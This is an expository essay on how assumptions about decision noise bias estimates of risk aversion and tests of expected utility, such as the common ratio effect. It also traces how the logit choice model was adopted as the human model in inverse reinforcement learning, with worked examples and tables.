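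Another fix is to give more risk-averse people higher precision. Wilcox fitted strong utility separately to 53 people who had each made 500 choices in John Hey's 2001 experiment, and found that the logarithm of precision rose almost linearly with the coefficient of risk aversion. The slope was 4.24, so a person with a coefficient of 1 had about eight times the precision of a person with 0.5. This slope was just above 4.09, the value it had to exceed for greater risk aversion to predict safer choices for the spreads in that experiment.

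But this depends on the prizes. For lotteries over £100, £150 and £200, even the top of Wilcox's confidence interval for the slope (4.38) is too low, and the model again predicts that the most cautious people choose almost at random. Any fixed slope has the same problem once the lowest prize is large enough. Blavatskyy proved in 2011 that models which add shocks to expected utilities always fail for some pairs of options, even if one option in each pair is a sure amount.

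### A turning point for every pair

Apesteguia and Ballester's result covers far more than spreads. It applies to any two gambles where one is preferred at low levels of risk aversion and the other at high levels. They assume that the shocks to the gambles' expected utilities are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which covers both logit and probit. For every such pair, they prove that the probability of choosing the riskier gamble rises once risk aversion passes some level.

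In the proof, both expected utilities tend to zero as the coefficient of risk aversion grows without limit, so the gap between them does too, and the probability of choosing the riskier gamble tends to one half. At some finite coefficient the person strictly prefers the safer gamble, so this probability is below one half and must rise somewhere as the coefficient grows further. The proof then uses the derivative of utility with respect to the coefficient to show that the probability keeps rising once the coefficient is high enough.

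The theorem also holds for constant absolute risk aversion, the other common family of utility functions, in which adding the same sum to every prize doesn't change how gambles are ranked. Replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility or prospect theory doesn't remove the problem.

Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem requires every prize to be at least one unit of currency, a condition they state in a footnote. Holt and Laury's list violates it when the analyst enters the prizes in dollars, because the risky option can pay $0.10. The utility of ten cents falls without limit as risk aversion grows, so the model eventually predicts the safer option every time. In cents, the smallest prize is 10 and the theorem applies. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and a precision of 1, the predicted probability of choosing the safe option in the 50-50 row is 99% in dollars and 51% in cents.

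When precision is fixed, the same choice probability can therefore fit two different attitudes to risk. For example, a 33% chance of taking the $60 gamble fits coefficients of both 0.32 and 2. Fixed precision also caps the estimate for people who rarely take the gamble. At precision 1, no coefficient gives a chance below 22%, so if someone takes the gamble only 10% of the time, the best-fitting coefficient for this pair is 0.75, however cautious the person really is.

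With CRRA utility, the turning point falls towards the point of indifference as the prizes grow. Multiplying all the prizes in the example by 10 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.42, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it to about a third. The choice is then between $500 for sure and a gamble that pays $6,000 with a one-in-ten chance and $100 otherwise. At precision 1, a person with a risk-aversion coefficient of a third takes the gamble about once in eight million tries, while a person with a coefficient of 2 takes it 49.8% of the time.

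### Waiting for money

The same thing happens with patience. Suppose two plans pay $15,000 a year, except that one pays $21,000 in year 10 and the other pays $20,000 in year 5. For simplicity, assume people value money in proportion to its amount and discount it at a constant annual rate. People with a discount rate below about 4% prefer to wait for the larger bonus, and everyone else prefers the earlier one.

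Under logit, the chance of choosing the later bonus falls as the discount rate rises to 19%, then climbs back towards one half at higher rates. A very impatient person puts almost no value on either bonus, so the difference in value between them becomes small relative to the noise. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same happens with hyperbolic discounting, and with the version of discounting that adds an extra penalty to anything later than today, provided both plans pay the same amount today.

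The problem disappears if the earlier bonus arrives today and the plans differ at only one later date. Money received today is not discounted, so greater impatience can only widen the gap in favour of the earlier bonus.

For discounting, this is mostly a theoretical worry. In an experiment published in 2008, Steffen Andersen and colleagues asked Danish adults to choose between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum later. The lowest turning point among those questions is a discount rate of 425% a year, for 3,313 kroner in 25 months, and nobody needs to estimate rates that high. The turning point would fall to 24%, near the usual estimates for this population, only if the earlier payment were five years away.

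### The Danish gambles

In the risky half of the same experiment, the turning points are low enough to matter. Its 253 participants made 7,928 choices from lists in the style of Holt and Laury, with prizes from 50 to 4,500 kroner. Excluding the rows where one option simply pays more leaves 36 pairs of gambles, and 23 of them have a turning point below a coefficient of 0.75.

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted two models to these choices, strong utility with logit noise and the random preference model, in which the person draws a new coefficient for each choice. Each model included a small tremble. They fitted each model to everyone at once, then only to those who had chosen the safer gambles most often. They also tried keeping each model's precision at its full-sample value.

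| People included | Strong utility | Its precision | Strong utility, precision kept at 0.275 | Random preferences | Their precision | Random preferences, precision kept at 2.495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 0.66 | 0.275 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Most cautious half | 1.03 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 1.23 | 2.8 | 1.27 |
| Most cautious fifth | 1.47 | 128.8 | 0.71 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 1.92 |

The random preference model gave a risk-aversion coefficient about 14% higher than strong utility did for the full sample, and about 28% higher for the most cautious fifth. Apesteguia and Ballester interpret these differences as bias in strong utility, because the gap is larger for more cautious people, as their theory suggests. For discount rates, where the theory predicts little bias, the two models gave 27% and 26% a year.

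The columns with fixed precision are more striking than the headline comparison. With precision held at 0.275, the strong utility model estimates almost the same coefficient of risk aversion for the most cautious fifth of these Danes as for the average. When precision is free, the coefficient rises to 1.47, but precision also rises about 470-fold. It would be odd if the cautious Danes were hundreds of times more careful than the rest, and the random preference estimates show no such difference. The flattening of the utility function accounts for almost all of the rise in precision. At 2,000 kroner, a typical prize, the slope of the textbook function is 2,000^(−ρ), so raising the coefficient from 0.66 to 1.47 makes the function about 450 times flatter. For the most cautious half, both the flattening and the rise in precision are about 17-fold.

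### Models that keep the order

Contextual utility divides the gap by R, leaving only s − 0.1, which rises with risk aversion. Random preferences don't use utility gaps at all. A third approach converts each gamble into a sure amount of equal value and adds the noise to that amount. The table gives the chance of choosing the $60 gamble over $5 under each approach, with precisions chosen to keep the numbers readable.

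| Coefficient | Contextual utility, precision 5 | Random preferences, precision 2.5 | Noise on sure-money values, precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 61.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 29.1% | 19.6% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | below 0.01% | 1.8% |

In all three models, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble falls throughout as risk aversion rises, but only random preferences give this result for every pair of gambles in which greater risk aversion can only shift preference towards the safer one. Under random preferences, raising a person's typical coefficient of risk aversion shifts the whole distribution of draws upwards. Any draw that already favoured the safer gamble still favours it, and some that favoured the riskier one switch.

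The guarantee for contextual utility holds when the two lotteries share the same three possible prizes. Pratt's theorem then determines how the position of the single middle prize in the range changes with risk aversion. With more prizes, several positions change at different rates. Keffert and Schweizer give an example in which one lottery pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal chances and the other pays 4 or 7. The scaled gap in favour of the second, safer lottery peaks at 0.267, at a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5.5, then falls towards 0.25 as risk aversion increases further. At precision 10, this decline reduces the chance of choosing the safer lottery from 93.5% to 92.4%, a much milder failure than the one under strong utility.

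Adding noise to sure-money values works whenever one option is a sure amount, but when both options are gambles, greater risk aversion can predict riskier choices. For a choice between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000, the predicted share of safer choices starts to fall once the risk-aversion coefficient passes 1.67, well within the range of real people. This also affects estimation. For one of the Danish participants, the fit had one peak near a coefficient of 1, where other models also put this person, and a slightly higher peak at 3.23.

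Random preferences need a tremble to account for dominated choices, and they become awkward to use when more than one taste varies. With a single coefficient, the analyst finds the value at which the person is indifferent and calculates the probability of a draw above it. With several tastes, the analyst has to find a boundary in several dimensions and calculate the probability of a draw on one side of it. Wilcox left the prizes £0, £20 and £30 out of his comparison of models because he saw no transparent way to extend random preferences with rank-dependent utility to them.

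### Pairs where caution should not matter much

Keffert and Schweizer accept the criticism of strong utility but think that Wilcox, and Apesteguia and Ballester, ask too much of its replacements. In one of their examples, both lotteries pay 4 with probability one third. Otherwise the safer one pays 10 and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. With CRRA utility, everyone with a risk-aversion coefficient above 4.91 prefers the safer lottery. But an extremely cautious person considers almost only the worst outcome, which is 4 in both, and so is nearly indifferent between them. The preference for the safer lottery is strongest at a coefficient of 6 and then fades, so it would be hard to fault a model for predicting noisier choices beyond that point.

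Economists studying background risk had found the same thing in 1981. When extra risk affects only the best outcomes of a lottery, a person who is more risk averse in Pratt's sense may pay less to avoid it.

Keffert and Schweizer therefore measure the strength of a preference in money, as the amount one would have to add to every prize of the worse option to make it as good as the better one. They require the probability of choosing the safer option to rise with risk aversion only where this amount, measured in favour of the safer option, also rises steadily with risk aversion. Their own model, which adds noise to these amounts, meets this criterion, and the criterion still covers most pairs that experimenters use, including every choice between a gamble and a sure amount. To make the $60 gamble as good as $5, one would have to add $2.31 to each prize for a person with a coefficient of 0.75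 and $3.54 for a person with a coefficient of 2. The preference for the $5 gets stronger while logit moves the probability of choosing it back towards one half, so strong utility still fails the relaxed criterion in the original example.

### How much a free precision parameter absorbs

In their 2018 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Apesteguia and Ballester argued that random utility models "could yield biased estimations". Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, object that this does not prove the estimates are biased. If someone picks the $5, it follows only that their coefficient is probably above 0.185, whatever the curve does beyond that point. Estimation combines many such choices. Conte and Hey add a second question in which the chance of $60 is 0.3, which moves the point of indifference to 0.80. Someone who takes the gamble there but the $5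 in the original question gets a well-defined estimate between 0.185 and 0.80, whether or not the curve turns up.

If the person takes the $5 both times and precision is fixed at 1.5, the best estimate is about 1.5, which is the ceiling again. But if the analyst estimates precision too, the coefficient can go as high as the data push it, just as under random preferences. (With only two choices, both models push it to infinity.)

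Conte and Hey also maintain that the upturn is a feature of CRRA preferences that random utility captures and random preferences miss. But multiplying utility by 5^ρ removes the upturn in the example without changing any preference, so the upturn can't be a feature of the preferences.

Their simulations are better evidence. They took the published estimates for the full Danish sample as the truth, generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each model, and fitted both models to each data set. On its own data, each model recovered the true coefficient almost exactly (0.661 for strong utility and 0.752 for random preferences). On the other model's data, the strong utility estimate was 0.676 when the true value was 0.752, and the random preferences estimate was 0.696 when the true value was 0.661. So a lower estimate from strong utility doesn't by itself show bias, because we don't know which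 model produced the real choices.

The estimates from the real data, 0.661 and 0.752, look more like what random preferences would generate. But people in the sample differ in their tastes, and a model that draws a new coefficient for each choice can pick up those differences when the analyst pools everyone's choices. The simulations give everyone the same coefficient and precision, so they leave out this effect and can't test whether one precision suits people whose attitudes to risk differ.

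Keffert and Schweizer's comparison of common and individual precision does test that. A common precision forced strong utility's estimates into a narrow range, from −1 to 1, and for 164 of the 253 Danes the estimate differed by more than 0.2 from the one with individual precision. In each of the four other models, the two estimates were within 0.2 of each other for at least 199 people. With individual precision, strong utility did about as well as its rivals. It gave the best fit, sometimes tied, for 99 people, compared with 102 for random preferences and 104 for Keffert and Schweizer's model. With a common precision, it was best for only 32.

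Conte and Hey (2026) state in *REDRUM* that a change in the scale of utility leaves the best-fitting coefficient of risk aversion the same, even if the change depends on that coefficient, provided that the analyst estimates precision jointly with risk aversion and all the choices share one scale. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of precision and the utility gap, so precision can fully offset the change of scale.

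Much ordinary practice doesn't meet the proviso about scale, because the scale of utility differs between people with different coefficients and between small and large stakes. Suppose a person is equally consistent at both stakes and the analyst imposes one precision. The fit then pulls the coefficient towards 1, the only value at which scaling all the prizes leaves the utility gaps between options unchanged. The estimate therefore partly reflects how noise varies with stakes. Conte and Hey agree that distortions can arise when tasks have different effective scales, and find in simulations that letting the size of the error differ between groups of tasks restores stable estimates.

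Noise can differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to utility scales. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate from a large experiment that ignoring inattention errors on a complex but common type of question biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. Estimating a separate precision for each person doesn't fix this if the same person pays less attention to hard questions than to easy ones.

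Strong utility can therefore still give sound estimates of risk aversion when each person has their own precision and the questions are alike in stakes and difficulty. Even then, the fitted precisions depend on the unit of money and on each person's risk-aversion coefficient, so a higher precision doesn't mean that the person chose more carefully.

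## When noise looks like a violation of expected utility

Economists use choices between gambles to test expected utility theory as well as to measure attitudes to risk. The best-known evidence against the theory is the common ratio effect, which goes back to a thought experiment Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 (usually quoted in dollars), people choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. They also choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In the first question, 80% of people took the sure $3,000, but in the second, 65% chose the gamble on $4,000.

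The second question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If the utility of nothing is 0, the sure $3,000 is better when u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The 25% chance of $3,000 is better when 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), which is the same condition. So anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the sure $3,000 must also prefer the 25% chance of it. The second question amounts to a 25% chance of facing the first question and a 75% chance of getting nothing whichever option one picks, which gives no reason to switch. In prospect theory, people switch because they give extra weight to certainty, so a drop from 100% to 80% matters more to them than a drop from 25% to 20%.

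### The same pattern from logit noise

Suppose a person with square-root utility and precision 1 chooses between £49 for sure and an even chance of £100. The expected utilities are 7 and 5, and with a gap of 2 the person takes the sure money 88% of the time. Dividing the chances by four gives a 25% chance of £49 or a 12.5% chance of £100. The expected utilities are now 1.75 and 1.25, so the gap is 0.5 and the person takes the safer option only 62% of the time. They prefer the safer option in both choices but make more errors in the second because the expected utilities are closer.

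If many such people answer both questions and their errors are independent, their answers divide as follows.

| | Then takes the 25% chance of £49 | Then takes the 12.5% chance of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes £49 for sure | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| Takes the even chance of £100 | 7.4% | 4.5% |

Everyone in the example maximises expected utility, with errors, yet a third of them switch from the safer option to the riskier one and only 7% switch the other way. An analyst using the classic test would take this imbalance as evidence of a preference that violates expected utility, on the assumption that the two kinds of switch are equally common under the theory.

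For people who prefer the riskier option, the imbalance reverses. With a gap of 2 in favour of the gamble, the share choosing the safer option rises from 12% to 38% when the chances shrink. Experimenters have mostly used prizes for which a majority prefers the sure amount, so noise would usually produce an effect in the familiar direction. Ballinger and Wilcox raised this problem in 1997, and Graham Loomes raised it again in 2005.

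However, logit noise can lower the share choosing the safer option by at most about 27 percentage points when the chances fall to a quarter of their original values, whatever the person's precision and the size of the gap. Mixing people with different tastes and precisions doesn't raise this limit, because the drop in a population is the average of its members' drops. Probit raises it only to 29 points. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, the share fell by 45 points, from 80% to 35%.

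Weaker assumptions about noise can account for even that. In the appendix to a 2022 draft, McGranaghan and colleagues assume only that each person picks the option they prefer at least half the time. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both questions, but always choose it in the first and guess in the second, while everyone else always takes the riskier option. The share choosing the safer option then falls from two thirds to one third, although nobody's preferences violate expected utility. Any drop of up to 50 percentage points is possible under this assumption. If everyone must also be at least as noisy in the second question as in the first, the share can fall by at most half, so the lower limit for Kahneman and Tversky's second question would be 40%. They observed 35%, which is close enough for sampling error to explain the difference, since they had only 95 respondents.

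### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, separate the effect, which is a pattern in choices, from the preference that might lie behind it. They argue that the effect tells us little about the preference unless we make strong assumptions about noise. Their alternative is to ask each person for two amounts of money:

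- the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, say
- the prize that, with a 25% chance of winning it, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000

Under expected utility, both answers should be the same. Someone with a common ratio preference gives a larger amount in the second question, because $4,000 is more attractive there relative to the safer option. Noise can scatter one question's answers more widely than the other's, but if it scatters them evenly around the true value, neither answer is more likely to be larger. In a choice between two options, by contrast, greater noise moves the share choosing each option towards 50%.

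McGranaghan and colleagues found only six earlier common ratio studies with valuations. Two of these provided six usable comparisons, four of which leaned towards the common ratio preference and two against it. In their own online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic preference in either direction, although individuals differed a good deal. The same participants also made ordinary choices, and according to the published abstract, noise could generate a common ratio effect even among individuals without the preference.

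### What valuations can hide

Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid dispute this conclusion in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They criticise comparing the valuations by their averages or by how often the second amount is larger than the first.

The problem with averages arises because utility is curved. Take the person with square-root utility, who values an even chance of £100 at £25. Suppose noise raises or lowers the gamble's utility of 5 by 1, with equal chances. The person then says £16 or £36, which averages £26. In the second question, they name a prize that they would win only a quarter of the time, so the utility of that prize has to change by 4 to offset the same noise. They say £1 or £81, which averages £41. Their average answer rises by £15 even though they have no common ratio preference.

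McGranaghan and colleagues had already proved that comparing averages is biased in this way. But when utility is concave and the noise in expected utility is the same size in both questions, the bias makes a common ratio preference appear where there is none, so it can't explain why they didn't find one.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid go further and prove that, for gambles with a better than even chance of winning, some combination of constant relative risk aversion and symmetric noise can produce any pair of positive averages. The proof allows very large errors and allows the noise to differ between the two questions. For an 80% chance of $30 and square-root utility, the average valuation can lie anywhere from $19.20 to $38.40. An experimenter would notice the answers needed to get close to the top of that range, because half of them must be near zero and the other half near $76.80, more than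 twice what the gamble can pay.

Counting how often each amount is larger avoids the problem of curvature, but the result depends on how the two errors are related. Suppose the first answer is usually a little higher than the second and occasionally far lower. Each answer can still be distributed symmetrically around the true value, even though the first is larger most of the time. This pattern of error seems contrived, but there are better-established reasons to doubt that valuations are unbiased. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues note in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that research on preference reversals (where people price one gamble higher but choose the other) typically finds valuations biased relative to choices.

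### What counts as expected utility with noise

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question whether a model that adds a separate shock to each gamble's expected utility deserves to be called expected utility. If we include the shocks, the person's ranking of gambles at any moment almost certainly violates the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which the shocks affect the utilities of the prizes. With shocks e and f, the person takes the sure £49 when

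u(49) + e > 0.5[u(100) + f]

Dividing both sides by four gives the condition for the second question, so the two choice shares must be equal. This model, like other random preference models, therefore can't produce a common ratio effect. Adding a tremble of the same size to both questions moves both shares equally, so it can't produce the effect either.

We therefore need to know where the noise enters before we can tell whether the usual common ratio effect refutes expected utility. The test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend depends less on where the noise enters. They count a common ratio effect only if a majority chooses the safer option in the first question and a majority chooses the riskier one in the second. A single expected utility maximizer with logit noise can't produce this reversal, since their chance of choosing the better option never falls below one half. Of 143 experiments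 that Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed in 2023, 41% show the reversal and 7% show its opposite.

But most of this evidence pools different people, and the majority choice in a group can reverse even when no member's preference does. Suppose two thirds of a population are like the person in the logit example, while the other third always take the riskier option. Then 59% choose the safer option in the first question and 41% in the second. The majority has reversed, although everyone maximises expected utility with logit noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that pooled data are useful only to the extent that people share preferences. They argue that looser accounts of noise make expected utility almost impossible to reject. In a simulation of people who followed prospect theory, a test based on the loosest account rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the majority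 test rejected it in 9,727.

In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, majority reversals are much rarer, occurring in 10% of experiments in each direction. Their questions covered a wider range of prizes and probabilities, whereas earlier experimenters had mostly kept the sure amount between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payout. When one option is much better, even someone who overweights certainty picks it both times. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one prospect theory chooser across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The chooser reversed in only 383 of them, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payout.

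The choice of questions better explains why reversals are rare in choices than why valuations show no common ratio preference, because a valuation finds each person's own point of indifference. Later work by McGranaghan and colleagues also suggests that the preference may be present but weak. A Caltech seminar abstract for an earlier draft of *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reported "small but significant" common ratio preferences. The paper itself reports patterns across a wide range of questions that don't fit the leading alternatives to expected utility either.

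### Repeating the question to each person

Testing each person separately avoids the problem with pooled data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of lotteries, eleven times each, with other questions in between, and timed every answer. In one common ratio problem, the first pair was 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and the second was a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. Because people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer an option, researchers can infer which option someone prefers from choice frequencies and response times together, without assuming a particular noise distribution.

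The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. The same person often preferred the sure amount in one question and the riskier option in its scaled-down version. The researchers concluded that noise cannot explain these reversals if people maximise expected utility. When the timing evidence is inconclusive, the method does not identify a preference, so it can only underestimate how common the reversals are.

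This is the strongest evidence that the common ratio effect is more than noise, at least for some people in problems like these. It conflicts less with the 2024 result than it might seem to. The sure 16 francs is 95% of the gamble's average payout, which is within the range where earlier experimenters found the effect. McGranaghan and colleagues were looking for a systematic preference over a wider set of problems, and they reported large differences between individuals.

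### Errors that look like caution

Noise can distort measured attitudes to risk for the same reason that it distorts the common ratio test, because it pulls choice shares towards one half. In a list of choices like Holt and Laury's, analysts often count how many times a person picks the safer option. Suppose a person without errors would pick it k times out of ten. If the person chooses at random with probability e in each row, the expected count becomes

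k(1 − e/2) + (10 − k)e/2 = k + e(5 − k)

Errors therefore move the number of safe choices towards five, so someone who would otherwise make two looks more risk averse, and someone who would otherwise make seven looks less so.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, used this to challenge the finding, reported in several countries, that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more risk averse. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to complete two lists about a year apart. In the first list, a person who cares only about average payouts makes two safe choices, so errors make that person look cautious. In the second, the same person makes five safe choices and a moderately cautious person makes more than five, so errors make cautious people look bolder.

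If lower-scoring people simply make more errors, they should look more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second. Andersson and colleagues found this pattern. The correlation between the number of safe choices and the score on a test of 20 visual puzzles was −0.07 on the first list and +0.11 on the second. Among the 905 people who completed both lists and switched at least once in each, the correlations were −0.12 and +0.08. These correlations are small, but a stable link between ability and risk aversion would not change sign between lists. A habit of switching near the middle of any list would produce a similar pattern.

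Andersson and colleagues then combined the two lists and fitted a contextual utility model with constant relative risk aversion. When the model assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, each extra point on the ability test was associated with a 0.008 lower risk-aversion coefficient. When noise could vary with ability, the estimate halved to 0.004 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Higher scores were associated with clearly less noise. The first estimate was weak evidence of a link anyway, since its standard error was 0.005, and the change of sign between lists is more persuasive.

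Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, reached the same conclusion with a random preference model that also allowed for trembles. Using two lists that bias estimates in opposite directions reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because researchers can't know in advance where each person would switch. The model also had to let noise differ between people. Older people choose more noisily, and allowing for this gave a more precise estimate of how much risk aversion falls with age.

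Distinguishing error from caution matters for policy. People with lower cognitive ability, for example, are less likely to own shares. If they dislike the risk, encouraging them to invest would go against their preferences. But if they stay out of the market by mistake, Andersson and colleagues argue, simpler products or financial education might help them.

### Three ways to look for mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying improvable choices, using experiments with more than 4,000 people. A choice is improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew what the person wanted and could optimise perfectly would choose differently. The term covers sensible shortcuts as well as mistakes, since someone may save effort by accepting a slightly worse option.

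The first is to check whether people understood the essential facts about their options. By this standard, neither the common ratio effect nor risk aversion over small stakes looked improvable. But the researchers also set tasks that resembled lotteries but involved no risk, so each had an objectively best answer. The check missed a substantial share of the bad choices in those tasks, so it may have missed some in the risky tasks too.

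Another method is to ask people how confident they are in their choices and treat low confidence as a sign of error. This led to the odd conclusion that the people whose choices could be improved were those who did not show the common ratio effect or small-stakes risk aversion. Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often had little to do with the quality of the decision. Some people were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, while others were almost indifferent between the options or unsure what they ought to care about.

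The remaining method, pattern matching, compares the risky tasks with the riskless ones. If people show the same pattern in the riskless tasks, where it is clearly wrong, the researcher infers that it is also an error in the risky tasks. By this test, both the common ratio effect and small-stakes risk aversion were improvable. But much of the match came from people who thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When people understood the tasks, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the riskless ones.

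Bernheim and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings and pattern matching, in their current form, are poorly suited to finding errors that comprehension checks miss. Their results suggest that the common ratio effect is something other than simple confusion. But a person can understand every option and still misjudge which they prefer, and none of the three methods reliably detects this mistake.

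The best choice to make on people's behalf depends on whether the noise is error, as it did for the person choosing between a sure £36 and a £100 gamble. In the population where one third always take the riskier option, 59% choose a 12.5% chance of £100 over a 25% chance of £49. If they all maximise expected utility but sometimes err, 43% of those who chose the £100 gamble did so by mistake, and an adviser who follows the majority picks the worse gamble for two thirds of the population. We can't separate people's values from their biases by observing their behaviour unless we assume something about how they err.

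## How the logit became the human model in reward learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how people err, just as economists need one to estimate risk aversion. In the field's founding work, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that people don't err and posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Over the next decade, other researchers replaced optimal behaviour with the logit model. They arrived at it in several ways, most of which didn't draw on economics.

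### A driver who sometimes takes the slow road

Reward learning describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. A person in some state takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ. In the simplest version, the analyst knows every part of the process except the reward.

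An action is worth what it earns now plus what it leads to. The action value Q*(s, a) measures this for action a in state s, on the assumption that the person acts perfectly from then on:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A perfect decision-maker always takes an action with the highest Q*.

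In one example, a driver loses one unit of reward per minute on the way to work, with no discounting. The direct road takes five minutes. The driver can instead head for a junction and choose there between a north road, which makes the whole trip five minutes, and a south road, which makes it six. Taking the direct road and heading for the junction both have an action value of −5.

Now suppose the driver takes the south road on one visit to the junction in ten. An analyst who assumes perfect behaviour has to conclude that the driver doesn't mind losing a minute, because a perfect driver who minded would never take that road. Choices like this are common in real data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that demonstrations may be imperfect, or may depend on things that the analyst's description of the world leaves out. Cundy and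 Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add weak willpower, inconsistent time preferences and poor foresight. The driver is nine times as likely to take the north road as the south road, so under the logit model, precision times how much the driver minds losing a minute is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Assuming perfect behaviour also leaves too many rewards that could explain what was observed. If every reward is zero, for example, every action is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the condition for optimality as a finite set of linear inequalities, and any reward that satisfies them all explains the behaviour. Economists had reasoned this way for decades under the name of revealed preference. In 1967 Sydney Afriat published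 a test of whether a list of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by picking the one under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This doesn't help with the driver above, because no reward can make each of the two roads better than the other.

### Boltzmann likelihoods

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect expert with one who is more likely to take an action the higher its value:

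P(a|s, r) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

This is the logit model, with action values as the values and α as the precision. Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of the probabilities of all the observed actions under that function. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior and rescaling gives each reward function a probability, so the analyst no longer has to pick one.

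Suppose the analyst sets α to 1 and considers three rewards equally likely before seeing the driver take the north road nine times and the south road once.

| Cost of a minute | Chance of the north road | Likelihood of the ten choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 | 2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.0160 | 34% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0306 | 64% |

The only one of the three that perfect behaviour allows, a cost of zero, is now the least likely.

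Ramachandran and Amir justified the exponential form only by saying that it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". Their formula for the posterior mistakenly treats the denominator as a constant, although it changes with the reward. Without the denominator, raising the reward by the same amount in every state makes the data look more probable, even though it changes no choice. Cundy and Filan, who work in the same framework, keep the denominator.

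In the 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents rather than people. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and used two imperfect agents, one that had stopped learning early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered the rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's did. This is evidence that allowing for error helps, but the tests don't show whether people's errors follow the logit formula.

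The same likelihood entered cognitive science as a theory of how people understand each other. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked which of several marked objects it was heading for. Under their theory, inverse planning, observers assume the figure chooses each step with a probability that rises with the exponential of β times its expected value, and infer the goal by Bayes' theorem. The models fitted people's judgements closely. But the experiment measured observers' inferences about an animated figure, so it supports the logit as a description of how people expect others to choose, which may differ from how people actually choose.

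### Noise over whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues start from what an analyst can justify believing. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of these, θ·f. The analyst knows the average features of the observed routes and wants to assign probabilities to all possible routes so that the expected features match those averages. Many distributions satisfy this condition, so they pick the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P, following a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. This choice adds no assumptions beyond the averages.

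To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of each route to zero gives

−ln P(route) − 1 + θ·f(route) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Σ exp(θ·f(other route))

where the sum covers every route, including this one. The result is a logit model in which the options are whole routes. The multipliers serve as the reward weights, with precision already folded in. Choosing them by maximum likelihood gives the same answer, because the likelihood peaks where the model's average features equal the observed ones.

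The derivation explains why an analyst who knows only the averages might use this distribution, but it doesn't show that the weights represent what drivers care about. If drivers turn left out of habit, the fitted reward for left turns goes up, and the principle of maximum entropy provides no way to detect the mistake.

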